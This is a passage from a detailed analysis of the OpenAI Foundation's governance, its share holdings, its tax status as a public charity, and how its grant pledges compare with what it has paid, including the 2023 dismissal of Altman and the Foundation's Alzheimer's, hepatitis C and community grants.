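The nine can weigh the benefit of the chips against the loss to shareholders when they act as directors of the company, but as directors of the Foundation they have to ask whether the charity is getting enough in return. The Foundation has no veto over most sales of shares. It could object, ask for compensation such as extra shares, or replace the company's directors, but the nine would then be challenging a decision they had just made on the company's board.

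The directors with two roles could instead step aside and let Kolter and Christiano act for the Foundation, advised by an independent lawyer and a valuation expert. Kolter and Christiano would need that advice because they are experts in AI, not corporate finance. This would be sensible, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether it has such a procedure. In September, Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose how directors manage their two roles and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

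In this example, the other shareholders give the Foundation some protection. The discount would cost Microsoft slightly more than the Foundation, so Microsoft would have a strong reason to object. The Foundation is more exposed when it alone bears the cost of a deal.

In July 2026, OpenAI proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5 percent of their shares, according to press reports cited by Not For Private Gain. OpenAI has not said whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, which could include the Foundation's.

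At the November valuation, 5 percent of the company was worth $62.5 billion. If the company issued new shares, it would dilute every owner, and the Foundation would bear about $14 billion of the cost. If the shares came from the Foundation, it would bear the full $62.5 billion, and Microsoft, employees and other investors would pay nothing. Nine people who owe duties to both organizations would choose between these options. The attorneys general could well challenge a gift of the Foundation's shares as a misuse of charitable assets, but they would have to find out about it in time.

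Replacing the nine with people who served only the charity would not remove every conflict. If the SSC delays a model, the Foundation's shares may lose value, and a 1 percent fall would cost the charity nearly $3 billion. Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant, which pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold, could tempt the Foundation to favor speed over caution. Any charity with nearly all its wealth in one AI company would face this problem, however independent its directors were.

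### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The clearest test of the nonprofit's control came on 17 November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board's six members were three co-founders of OpenAI (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Sutskever and the outsiders formed the majority against Altman. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

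The board's decision to remove Altman lasted four days. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, after which Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left. Altman later regained his board seat. Of the four directors who removed him, only D'Angelo still has a seat.

The board had a stronger legal position then than it does now. It controlled the business directly, and a simple majority could dismiss the chief executive. It still could not enforce its decision, because OpenAI depended on employees who could leave and investors who could withhold money. Both groups now have far more at stake, so a similar attempt might meet stronger resistance.

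But the episode doesn't prove that every such attempt would fail. Witnesses at the Musk trial blamed bad legal advice, but experts quoted in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) said poor governance was the more likely cause. A board might do better if it prepared a successor, explained its reasons and spoke to employees and investors first.

In a law journal article on how AI companies govern themselves, Fan and Nguyen connect the conflict to OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit board oversaw a for-profit business. On that view, some friction is unavoidable if the nonprofit takes its job seriously. The nonprofit and the company now have nearly identical boards, so there is much less friction, which makes the company easier to run but also removes a sign that anyone is checking it.

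### Is the control real?

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* also reported that he likened the Foundation to a corporate foundation, a charity that a business sets up and runs partly in its own interest. Transformer wrote that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. The community coalition that asked for a fully independent charity shared this concern.

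Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors' main loyalty is to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint them mostly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit when Musk was trying to buy the company. The newspaper noted that companies commonly use these powers to keep their founders in control. The Foundation's stock could therefore serve the public or protect the company's leaders, depending on who sits on its board.

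Weissman goes too far, because the board did try to impose its judgment in 2023, though it failed. After Weissman spoke, Kolter testified about two formal requests to delay models. This is better evidence, since nobody at the company resisted. But D'Angelo and Nakasone sit on both the SSC and the company's board. The testimony also doesn't cover how long the delays lasted or how much they cost, so it is hard to tell whether the committee has ever insisted on something the company badly wanted to avoid.

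Taylor's testimony at the same trial suggested otherwise. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the Foundation isn't a research laboratory. But he chairs both boards, and he left out the oversight role that the two states had made a condition of the deal.

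OpenAI says the Foundation and the company share directors to "avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who attend the company's meetings do learn about problems early, and a separate board could end up relying on whatever managers chose to tell it. But Kolter's arrangement largely addresses this concern, because he attends the company's meetings and receives its papers without having a vote there. OpenAI could give every Foundation director the same access and let other people direct the company.

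The directors' legal duties to the charity are another reason to take its control of the company seriously. Either attorney general could sue a director who knowingly sacrificed the charity's interests to help the company. But these duties are much less effective against a director who sincerely believes that whatever is good for the company is good for humanity, and OpenAI's leaders have often argued something close to that.

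Christiano's appointment is the best recent sign of the board's independence. When he joined, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He said he was joining because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. A board that wanted only agreeable members would probably not have chosen him. Some other AI safety researchers were disappointed, arguing that ties to OpenAI have made people in their field less candid about the company.

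However, he and Kolter both joined to work on safety, and neither has a background in managing a large investment or giving money away. Desmond-Hellmann, who ran the Gates Foundation for six years, has the most experience of large-scale philanthropy among the directors, but she also sits on the company's board. If the charity's financial interests conflicted with the company's, the two directors free to take only the charity's side would be working outside their field. There seems to be no public example since the deal closed of the Foundation's board refusing the company something to protect the charity's money.

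## How shares become money for grants

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares and the warrant, so to make grants on the scale of that wealth, it has to turn some of the shares into cash. It could probably raise several billion dollars a year even before OpenAI lists on a stock exchange. But US tax law doesn't require it to spend that much, because it counts as a public charity. A private foundation with the same $167 billion would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year.

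### Selling before a listing

The Foundation could sell shares directly to an investor. It would probably need OpenAI's consent, since private companies usually restrict who can buy their shares. OpenAI hasn't published any such terms for the Foundation. *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that Thrive, another large shareholder, was quietly selling part of its OpenAI stake.

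Employees usually sell through a tender offer, in which the company arranges for many holders to sell at one price. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold shares in the $6.6 billion sale of October 2025. OpenAI let each person sell up to $30 million, and about 75 people reached that limit. The Foundation would need very different terms, because $30 million would cover little more than one day of spending at $8.4 billion a year.

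OpenAI could also buy the shares itself, as it reportedly did with about $7 billion of employees' shares (Newsquawk, *OpenAI reportedly buys back USD 7bln of employee shares*), but that would use up cash it needs while it is losing money. Outside buyers are usually a small group of specialist funds, and they pay close to the price in the latest funding round.

The Foundation could raise $8.4 billion by selling about 3 percent of its shares at the November 2026 price. Investors put more than $8.4 billion into OpenAI that month alone, so there is probably enough demand. But investors who buy the Foundation's shares might otherwise have bought new shares, which would fund the company. The nine directors who sit on both boards therefore have a reason to let the company raise money first.

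### Selling in or after a listing

A stock market listing would make selling shares much easier. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described public markets as "much bigger than the private markets" in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). OpenAI said in June that it had not decided when to list and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. It has since aimed to list in 2027.

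The Foundation could sell some shares in the initial public offering (IPO) itself, if the company and its banks agreed. Otherwise it would probably have to wait, because existing owners usually sign a lock-up agreement that stops them selling for about 180 days after the listing. If OpenAI listed in the middle of 2027, the Foundation's first sales after the lock-up might come around the end of that year.

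After that, US securities rules would limit how fast the Foundation could sell, because it controls the company. In any three months, a controlling shareholder can normally sell no more than 1 percent of the company's shares or an average week's trading volume, whichever is greater. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1 percent is $12.5 billion, so the Foundation could sell at least $50 billion a year. It could sell more through an offering registered with the regulator.

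The overlap between the boards would also limit when the Foundation could sell shares. Directors who know the company's unpublished results can't lawfully trade on them, so the Foundation would have to sell during approved periods or on a schedule fixed in advance.

### Dividends, loans and gifts

Dividends would let the Foundation raise cash without selling shares. OpenAI says all shareholders own the same type of ordinary stock, so it would have to pay dividends to all of them. It would have to distribute about $36 billion, most of a year's revenue at its November rate, for the Foundation to receive $8.4 billion on a 23 percent stake. OpenAI is very unlikely to do that while it is losing money and still raising more from investors.

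The Foundation could instead borrow against its shares. It would keep all the gains if the share price rose, but would owe interest. At 6 percent, a $10 billion loan costs $600 million a year. If the Foundation paid nothing for ten years, the debt would grow to about $18 billion. Borrowing makes most sense as a way to fund grants until the shares are listed, because the Foundation would eventually have to sell shares to repay the loan. If the price fell far enough, the lender could demand more shares as security or sell the ones it held.

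The company could also donate cash to the Foundation. A $1 billion gift would reduce the company's value by about $1 billion, and the Foundation would bear 23 percent of that loss through its shares. Its net gain would be about $770 million, at the other shareholders' expense. The company's directors can justify some giving under its public purpose, but investors might not tolerate billions of dollars a year. Relying on such gifts would also make the Foundation dependent on the company it is meant to control.

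Finally, the Foundation could give shares directly to a university or another charity. That would transfer wealth quickly, but the recipient would have the same trouble selling the shares.

### Which of these has the Foundation used?

The public record doesn't show how the Foundation's shares become money for grants, but it does show that the Foundation got cash from somewhere. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists total assets of $14.7 million at the end of that year. In 2025 the nonprofit made about $41 million in grants, EconoTimes reported. Spending all its assets would have left it $26 million short of paying them in full. By early December 2026 it had paid out several hundred million dollars more over eight months, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

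There seem to be no public reports of the Foundation selling shares. The money could have come from a gift or loan from the company, or from an unannounced private share sale. The terms matter because a loan, for example, would mean that the Foundation's directors were supervising a company to which their own charity owed money.

The Foundation's tax returns should eventually settle most of this. The standard form lists donations, investment income and debts separately, and counts gains from selling shares as investment income. But nonprofits file many months after the year ends. Sam Altman signed the 2024 return in November 2025, so the return covering the much larger payments of 2026 may not appear until late 2027.

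### Sell now or hold?

So far, the Foundation has gained by waiting to sell. Shares worth $8.4 billion at the closing price in October 2025 were worth about $18 billion by November 2026, so keeping them left the Foundation with roughly $10 billion more to give away.

But the value of nearly everything the Foundation owns depends on one company. Suppose it holds $288 billion of OpenAI shares, roughly the November figure, and considers selling a quarter of them. The table assumes that it could sell at the full price and that the $72 billion raised would keep its value.

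| What the share price does next | Foundation keeps every share | Foundation sells a quarter first |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | $144 billion | $180 billion |
| Stays the same | $288 billion | $288 billion |
| Doubles | $576 billion | $504 billion |

Selling first avoids a $36 billion loss if the price halves but gives up a $72 billion gain if it doubles. An investor who thought these outcomes equally likely, and cared only about the average result, would keep all the shares. A charity has reasons to be more careful, because it may have promised grants in dollars, and researchers who have hired staff can't easily shrink a project when OpenAI's share price falls. If the price halved, the charity would also have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, at a time when buyers were scarce.

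The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that criticized the restructuring, planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case an AI bubble burst. The Foundation would give up less control by diversifying than most founding shareholders would, because it could sell ordinary shares and keep its power to appoint directors.

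A charity that owned AI shares would be richest if AI replaced a great deal of paid work, which is also when people would need its help most. This is a respectable argument for concentrating its holdings in AI, but a mixture of AI companies' shares would be a better hedge than OpenAI's alone. If Anthropic's or Google's AI replaced most of those jobs, OpenAI's shares might be worth little and the need would be just as great.

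The Foundation also has to consider how the timing of a grant affects what it achieves. Money for testing dangerous models or preparing for engineered diseases may do far more good before the danger arrives than a larger sum would afterwards. OpenAI presented the new structure as a way to get resources to the charity before AGI exists. If AI is advancing as fast as OpenAI says, the Foundation has a reason to sell some shares soon, at least for this kind of work. Basic medical research can probably wait longer, although the delay would harm patients.

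### What US tax law asks of a private foundation

US law divides charities into private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, and public charities, which typically get it from many people or from government. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. This status affects how much it must spend and whether it can keep control of OpenAI.

| Rule | Private foundation | Public charity |
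|---|---|---|
| Yearly payout | About 5 percent of investment assets | No general minimum |
| Stake in a business | Usually at most 20 percent of the voting stock, less what insiders hold | No general limit |
| Deals with insiders | Mostly banned, even at a fair price | Allowed at a fair price |
| Tax on investment income | 1.39 percent | Usually none |

Under section 4942 of the tax code, grants and reasonable running costs both count toward the 5 percent payout requirement. A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay, and it owes a 30 percent tax on any shortfall. If it paid out none of an $8.4 billion requirement, the first penalty would be about $2.5 billion.

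The insider rules cover people such as directors, large donors and their families. A private foundation generally can't rent office space from one of its directors, even at a discount, though it can use the space for free. A public charity can pay a fair rent, but if it overpays, the insider has to return the excess and owes a tax on it. OpenAI reported no such "excess benefit" transactions on its 2024 return.

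The limit on business holdings would change OpenAI the most. According to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, a private foundation can generally hold up to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, minus the percentage that insiders hold. Treasury rules measure voting stock mainly by its power to elect directors, and the Class N stock gives the Foundation the power to elect all of them. The Foundation would therefore hold 100 percent by that measure, although it owns only 23 percent of the ordinary shares.

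So to comply, a private foundation would have to give up most of its power to choose the company's directors, because selling ordinary shares wouldn't be enough. If that power passed to the ordinary shareholders, the Foundation would need to sell about 3 percent of the company, worth nearly $40 billion, or wait for dilution to bring it below the limit. It could keep most of the money but would lose control, and with it the main concession the two attorneys general won.

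### Why the Foundation counts as a public charity

In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders believed a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for the mission. To keep that status, the nonprofit relies on a test of where its income comes from. At least a third of its support over five years must normally come from the public:

public support ÷ total support = $7.69 million ÷ $8.87 million = 86.75 percent

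These figures come from the 2024 return and cover 2020 to 2024. The top line is gifts, and the bottom line adds $1.2 million of investment income, mostly interest. A charity that would soon report $167 billion in assets therefore passed the test with less than $8 million in donations, nearly all received in 2020 and 2023.

The Foundation could pass the public support test because the formula ignores wealth and leaves out gains from selling assets. It could sell $10 billion of OpenAI shares, and the gain wouldn't change the percentage. Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar at the nonprofit law program of the University of California, Los Angeles, explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* how the Foundation continues to qualify as a public charity after the recapitalization.

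Whether the Foundation keeps passing the public support test depends on small sums. Interest and dividends raise total support without raising public support, so the Foundation needs at least $1 of qualifying gifts for every $2 of investment income. The gifts from 2020 have already dropped out of the five-year window, and those from 2023 will drop out with the 2028 return. If the Foundation received no new gifts, about $9 million of investment income across 2025 and 2026 would bring public support below a third of total support. At 4 percent interest, $225 million in the bank earns that much in a year.

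A charity that gets less than a third of its support from the public can still qualify if that share stays above 10 percent and the charity shows that it operates like a publicly supported organization. The Foundation could also seek donations, but one large donor wouldn't be enough. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of total support, unless the donor is a government or a publicly supported charity. A billion-dollar gift from the company would therefore lower the Foundation's percentage. Seventeen or more unrelated donors could supply the necessary third. If the Foundation earned $20 million a year in interest, they would need to give only about $10 million a year in total.

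The test becomes much harder to pass if the Foundation diversifies. Suppose it sold a quarter of its shares and put the $72 billion into ordinary investment funds that paid 2 percent a year. It would then receive $1.4 billion a year in dividends and interest and need more than $700 million of qualifying gifts every year to stay above a third. If it failed the test and didn't fit another category of public charity, it would become a private foundation and be subject to the limit on business holdings.

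The tax rules therefore give the Foundation a reason to keep its wealth in OpenAI shares, which pay no dividends, and to sell only what it is about to spend. It could partly avoid this problem by buying other investments that pay little income. But if the board wanted to keep control of OpenAI, it would have to plan any large diversification around a test that Congress designed for charities that rely on donations.

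Congress could also change the rules. Aprill's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* describes a growing debate in Congress about the oversight of tax-exempt organizations. Some members worry about the tax lost when founders of AI companies donate shares, because the founders can deduct the full market value and never pay tax on the gain. That concern is about donors, but the debate could easily extend to the OpenAI Foundation, which is the largest charity.

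### What would 5 percent come to?

The payout depends on the date and on whether the warrant is included in the assets used to calculate it. A private foundation would normally have to include an investment like the warrant, even though the foundation can't spend it.

| Assets counted | Value | 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, end of 2025 | $140 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Shares and warrant, end of 2025 | $167 billion | $8.4 billion |
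| Shares, November 2026 | about $288 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Shares and warrant, November 2026 | $335 billion to $360 billion | $17 billion to $18 billion |

If the Foundation sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, it would still have about 60 percent of them after ten years and 46 percent after 15. The value of the stake would hold steady if the share price rose by about 5.3 percent a year. Selling at this rate would slowly reduce the Foundation's share of any enormous success, but it wouldn't use up the stake quickly.

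### The case for a required payout

Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a $130 billion nonprofit with no obligation to distribute its resources deserved everyone's attention. His concern is reasonable because the Foundation's directors can always justify waiting on the grounds that the shares might be worth more next year. Most of them also help run a company that would prefer that its largest shareholders not sell. A fixed payout percentage would force the directors to plan how to raise cash and would give the attorneys general something definite to check.

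Congress and the Treasury already apply a payout rule to one kind of public charity, a type of "supporting organization" that exists to fund other charities, according to the tax return's instructions. It must distribute the greater of 85 percent of its income or 3.5 percent of its assets. On $167 billion, 3.5 percent would be about $5.8 billion a year. But these organizations also face the limit on business holdings, so applying all the same rules to the Foundation would threaten its control of OpenAI. To avoid that, Congress would have to write a payout rule without that limit.

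The Foundation has the strongest reasons to give slowly in its first few years. In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee and gave away $7.6 million. Reaching $8.4 billion would mean giving about 1,100 times as much, and a staff that small would probably waste much of the money or hand it to whoever could absorb it fastest. Taylor named the Foundation's first chief financial officer only in March 2026, when he expected it to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A required payout based on the price of unlisted shares could also force the Foundation to sell at a discount, or leave it owing a percentage of a valuation that had since collapsed.

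Those are good reasons for a gradual start, and the law on private foundations allows for one. A new foundation that sets money aside for specific projects can pay out as little as 20 percent of the normal amount for its first full year, then 40, 60 and 80 percent in the next three years. On assets of $167 billion, the minimum would be about $1.7 billion for 2026, $3.3 billion for 2027, $5.0 billion for 2028 and $6.7 billion for 2029, before rising to the full $8.4 billion. Taylor's $1 billion is below the 2026 figure, but not unreasonably far below it.

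The argument that the shares are hard to sell also applies only until OpenAI has listed and any lock-up has ended. After that, the Foundation could lawfully sell several times the benchmark amount each year. If it were still spending around $1 billion a year by 2029, a shortage of buyers or staff would be a weak explanation.

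## How to check the pledges against what was paid

The Foundation has reportedly approved about $1 billion in grants since the spring of 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars. Its largest pledge, $25 billion, still has no deadline. For most of its big programs, the Foundation has published the total but not the amount each recipient gets, so outsiders can't yet add up the grants and compare them with the pledges.

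### Four amounts that are easy to confuse

A charity makes a pledge when it announces that it intends to spend a sum, often before choosing any recipients. It approves a grant when it commits money to a particular organization, and may then pay in installments over several years. The recipient spends some of the money on its own staff, and may pass some to other groups, before anything reaches the people the grant is for.

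The Foundation's hepatitis C grant will go through all of these stages. In August 2026, Makanju announced a $100 million commitment to the Common Health Coalition, a US health collaborative, in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*. Local partnerships and nonprofits will receive the initial funds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*. Suppose the Foundation pays $30 million in the first year and the coalition passes $20 million of it to local groups. The Foundation could still truthfully describe a $100 million grant in a press release, although local groups would have received a fifth of that and might not have cured anyone yet.

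| Commitment | Pledged | Approved | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases and AI resilience, October 2025 | $25 billion, no end date | More than $230 million nearly final in spring 2026 | No figure |
| All programs, March 2026 | At least $1 billion within a year | About $1 billion by December 2026 | Several hundred million dollars |
| First People-First AI Fund, 2025 | $50 million | $50 million | $40.5 million due by the end of 2025 |
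| Second People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | $50 million | No figure |

There is no column for what reached the people meant to benefit, because the Foundation doesn't seem to have published that for any of its pledges.

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The $1 billion Taylor announced includes early spending toward the $25 billion, and the second People-First fund counts toward the $1 billion. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, noted that the $25 billion came without a time frame. Zaremba comes closest to giving one, promising the money "in the years ahead" in a footnote to *Resilience in the age of AI*.

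EconoTimes reported that the Foundation's grants for 2025 came to about $41 million across more than 200 organizations. Nearly all of that must be the first wave of the People-First fund, which awarded $40.5 million to 208 groups in December. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits* reported that the Foundation would pay the money by the end of the year. But a grant total on a tax return doesn't prove the money was paid, because charities that use accrual accounting generally record a grant when they promise it.

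### Where the December figures come from

The $1 billion approved and the several hundred million paid are the most important figures here and the hardest to trace. 凤凰网 and TMTPost both reported them on 4 December 2026 without naming who supplied them. TMTPost attributes them to the Foundation's tax filing, but that filing can't be the source because it covers 2025 and the approvals came in the eight months before December 2026.

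凤凰网 says The New York Times obtained the filing, so the newer figures may also come from the newspaper, perhaps through a Foundation spokesperson. The Foundation doesn't seem to have published them. In an August appeal for job applicants, it wrote only that it was "well on our way" to the $1 billion.

In March, Taylor wrote that the Foundation expected to "invest" at least $1 billion over the next year, which runs to late March 2027. Whether it has kept that promise depends on whether "invest" means approving grants or paying them. If the figures are right, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants about four months early, but the amount it had paid was still several hundred million dollars short.

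### How large the sums are next to the assets

| Amount | Share of the $167 billion held at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| $41 million granted in 2025 | 0.02% |
| $1 billion approved in 2026 | 0.6% |
| $25 billion pledged | 15% |

The first percentage is a poor measure of generosity because the Foundation had held its shares for only about two months when the year ended, and OpenAI had promised the People-First money in July. The $41 million was more than five times what the nonprofit gave in 2024, but less than the $51 million Beaty says it spent in 2018, when it still ran the research laboratory.

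The 2026 figures are a fairer test. The Foundation approved $1 billion in eight months, a rate of $1.5 billion a year. That is 0.9 percent of its year-end assets, compared with the 5 percent benchmark for private foundations. It has paid out less than it approved, 0.2 to 0.3 percent of those assets if "several hundred million" means $300 million to $500 million.

The $25 billion pledge equals 15 percent of the Foundation's year-end assets, but it has no deadline, so the yearly amount is unknown. The pledge would come to 3 percent of those assets a year if spread over five years, or 0.6 percent if spread over 25. It is also fixed in dollars, while the shares have risen. At the November 2026 share price, $25 billion is only about 7 percent of the value of the Foundation's shares and warrant.

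### What the programs pay for

The Foundation's first large medical grants are for Alzheimer's disease. In April 2026, Trefethen wrote in *AI for Alzheimer's* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions. That averages about $17 million per institution, but he didn't give the individual amounts.

One collaborator, the Arc Institute in California, exposes lab-grown clusters of brain cells to different combinations of genetic and environmental risks. It trains AI models on the results and uses the models to choose the next experiments. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington designs molecules that act on proteins involved in the disease, and neurologists at Mass General Brigham are to help test them. Trefethen also wants to test treatments whose patents have expired, such as the shingles vaccine, because there is suggestive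 evidence for them but no company has a reason to fund a trial. Testing them is a good use of charitable money whether or not AI turns out to help. He acknowledges that more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs have gone into clinical trials since 2000, and that almost all failed or had unwanted side effects.

A second medical program pays for public data. Taylor wrote that the Foundation would help create open datasets and persuade owners of closed ones to release them where they responsibly can. Trefethen's example is EvE Bio, a nonprofit that screens compounds against many biological targets so researchers anywhere can use the results to predict a drug's effects. He gave no amount for this either.

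Less is public about AI resilience. Zaremba wrote in the spring that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million across four areas:

- biosecurity, with priority for defenses that work against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks
- cybersecurity, mainly for important organizations that can't afford strong defenses
- the safety of AI models, including independent institutions to evaluate them
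- the effects of AI on young people.

He named no recipients and said the Foundation would share the grants "publicly soon". At the start of October, his essay was still the latest news about the program on the OpenAI Foundation's home page. Until a list appears, outsiders can't check whether any of the money pays for testing OpenAI's own models, work that critics feared the Foundation would avoid.

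The hepatitis C grant is much more specific. Makanju wrote that a cure has existed for more than a decade, yet two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. The money will pay for tools that search patient records for people who have fallen out of care, starting in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Another partnership, which the Rockefeller Foundation announced, offers $50 million to help cities improve public services with AI. It is unclear how the two foundations are splitting the cost.

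The People-First AI Fund makes much smaller grants to US community groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the last $9.5 million of the first fund went mostly to health organizations, including Dollar For, which helps low-income patients apply to have hospital bills forgiven. The Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the second fund's recipients, 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. They share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each, and include JustFix, which helps New York renters facing eviction, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop, which wants to make its concert archive searchable.

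These grants and partnerships add up to about $390 million, or $440 million if the Foundation is paying for the entire cities partnership. A further $250 million for work and the economy would bring the total to at most $690 million. That leaves at least $310 million of the $1 billion in reported approvals unmatched. Some of it may belong to the projects on health data, farm forecasting and voice technology that the Foundation announced in September, and some of the totals were minimums. But an outsider can't yet match the $1 billion to a list of grants. That should be possible once the 2026 tax return is out.

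### What happened to the jobs program

In March, Taylor listed "jobs and economic impact" as one of the four areas that would share the $1 billion, and promised more detail within weeks. Beaty's headline treated that area as the main purpose of the pledge. In May the Foundation committed an initial $250 million. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, divided this money among three tasks: measuring how AI changes the economy, helping workers through the disruption, and designing ways to share the gains if wages become a smaller share of income.

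They were skeptical of relying on retraining, saying the evidence for it is mixed. They were also interested in wage insurance and easier access to unemployment benefits. For the longer term, they wanted to study public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska.

The Foundation expected to announce the first initiatives "later this year". As of early December 2026, it doesn't seem to have announced any grants under the program's name. Its August recruitment appeal left jobs off the list of areas that would share the $1 billion. By October, its home page listed three priority programs, with civil society where the March announcement might have led readers to expect jobs.

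That doesn't prove the Foundation has dropped the subject. Zaremba described it as a separate program within a broader resilience agenda, and the home page called its three programs "initial". The Foundation is also a founding partner of RAISE US, a worker-retraining nonprofit led by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo (Constantin, 2026, *RAISE US*). The size of the Foundation's contribution doesn't seem to be public. If RAISE US is the main jobs grant so far, the Foundation has started with the approach its own staff considered least certain to work.

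The company has also made grants on the same subject. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced awards to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience, following up on policy proposals the company published in April. These awards are easy to mistake for the Foundation's, as is a $2 million call for research on AI and mental health, which Newsday attributed to the for-profit business. Neither should count toward the Foundation's $1 billion unless the Foundation pays for it.

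### How the Foundation chooses recipients

Community groups apply through an open call. Nearly 3,000 applied to the first fund, and about 7 percent got a grant in the first wave. An outside observer quoted by Newsday had expected more applicants because the form was simple, the grants were large and recipients could spend them as they liked.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* gives the rules for the second fund. Most applicants had to be US charities with yearly budgets between $500,000 and $10 million, and the Foundation expected to favor those between $1 million and $8 million. They needed no experience with AI but had to show a genuine interest in it. University centers could not apply. These rules favor established local organizations and exclude small volunteer groups and anyone working mainly outside the United States.

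For most of the money, the Foundation's staff seem to have approached research institutions and large partners directly, which is normal for grants of this size and probably sensible in specialized science. Trefethen thanked outside scientific reviewers for informing the Alzheimer's strategy, which is different from having them judge each grant. For the last $9.5 million of the first People-First fund, OpenAI planned to rely on recommendations from its board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025).

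The speed of grantmaking is also a concern. In August, several months into the year of its $1 billion pledge, the Foundation was still hiring for more than 20 posts, including a head of grant operations to build the systems for making grants on this scale.

### What the Nonprofit Commission asked for

The People-First fund grew out of advice from a temporary panel. In April 2025, while the two attorneys general were still reviewing its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) appointed four advisers to its Nonprofit Commission:

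- Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union
- Monica Lozano, a former newspaper publisher
- Robert Ross, who had run a large Californian health foundation
- Jack Oliver, a lawyer and businessman.

They had 90 days to gather views from nonprofits and affected communities and report to the board. Their advice was not binding.

According to Beaty, the commission recommended, among other things, that OpenAI give its nonprofit significantly more resources and, when deciding what to fund, consult communities extensively about how AI was affecting them.

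The nonprofit did get more resources, but the commission can't take much credit for the shares, because the attorneys general were negotiating over the same assets. The commission's influence on the People-First fund is clearer. OpenAI promised the first $50 million in July 2025 in response to the recommendations, and its *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation* (2025) described the fund as reflecting the commission's input. The Foundation then renewed the fund and changed its focus areas after feedback from communities.

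The Foundation has only partly followed the advice on consultation. Taylor wrote that the Foundation had talked to unions, small business owners and civil society groups about jobs, and Siddarth and Zaremba invited the public to describe what AI was doing to their work. But jobs is the area with the fewest visible grants. For Alzheimer's and AI resilience, where far more money has gone, the Foundation has mostly described conversations with experts. Consulting experts may be the right way to pick a laboratory, but it doesn't help a community decide whether laboratories should come first. The two People-First funds together equal 0.4 percent of the $25 billion pledge.

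### Whether anyone will measure the results

It is too early to expect results from grants made in 2026, but some grants will be much easier to judge than others. The hepatitis C program has the clearest target, which is to at least double cure rates over two years. To judge the program, an evaluator would need cure rates from before it began and from similar places that didn't take part. Suppose participating states went from curing 10 percent of patients a year to 20 percent, while similar states went from 10 to 14 percent. The program would have met its target, but it would explain only about six points of the ten-point increase.

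Unrestricted grants are harder to evaluate because the recipient may spend the money on rent or salaries. Many nonprofits prefer them for that reason, and they are often a good way to support an organization that already works well. The successes in the Foundation's announcements mostly seem to predate its grants. The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina had already used AI to help schools double their Medicaid revenue for student mental health, and Dollar For had removed more than $150 million in medical debt. Those records are reasons to choose the two organizations, but they don't show what the grants achieved.

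Siddarth and Zaremba promised to evaluate support for workers rigorously, judging it by whether people end up with better work and more stability. The Foundation doesn't seem to have promised independent evaluation of all its programs.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as whether the wealth pays for charity. He is right that grants are only part of the mission, but they are the part for which the Foundation can say exactly how much it spent and on whom.

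### Do the grants help OpenAI's business?

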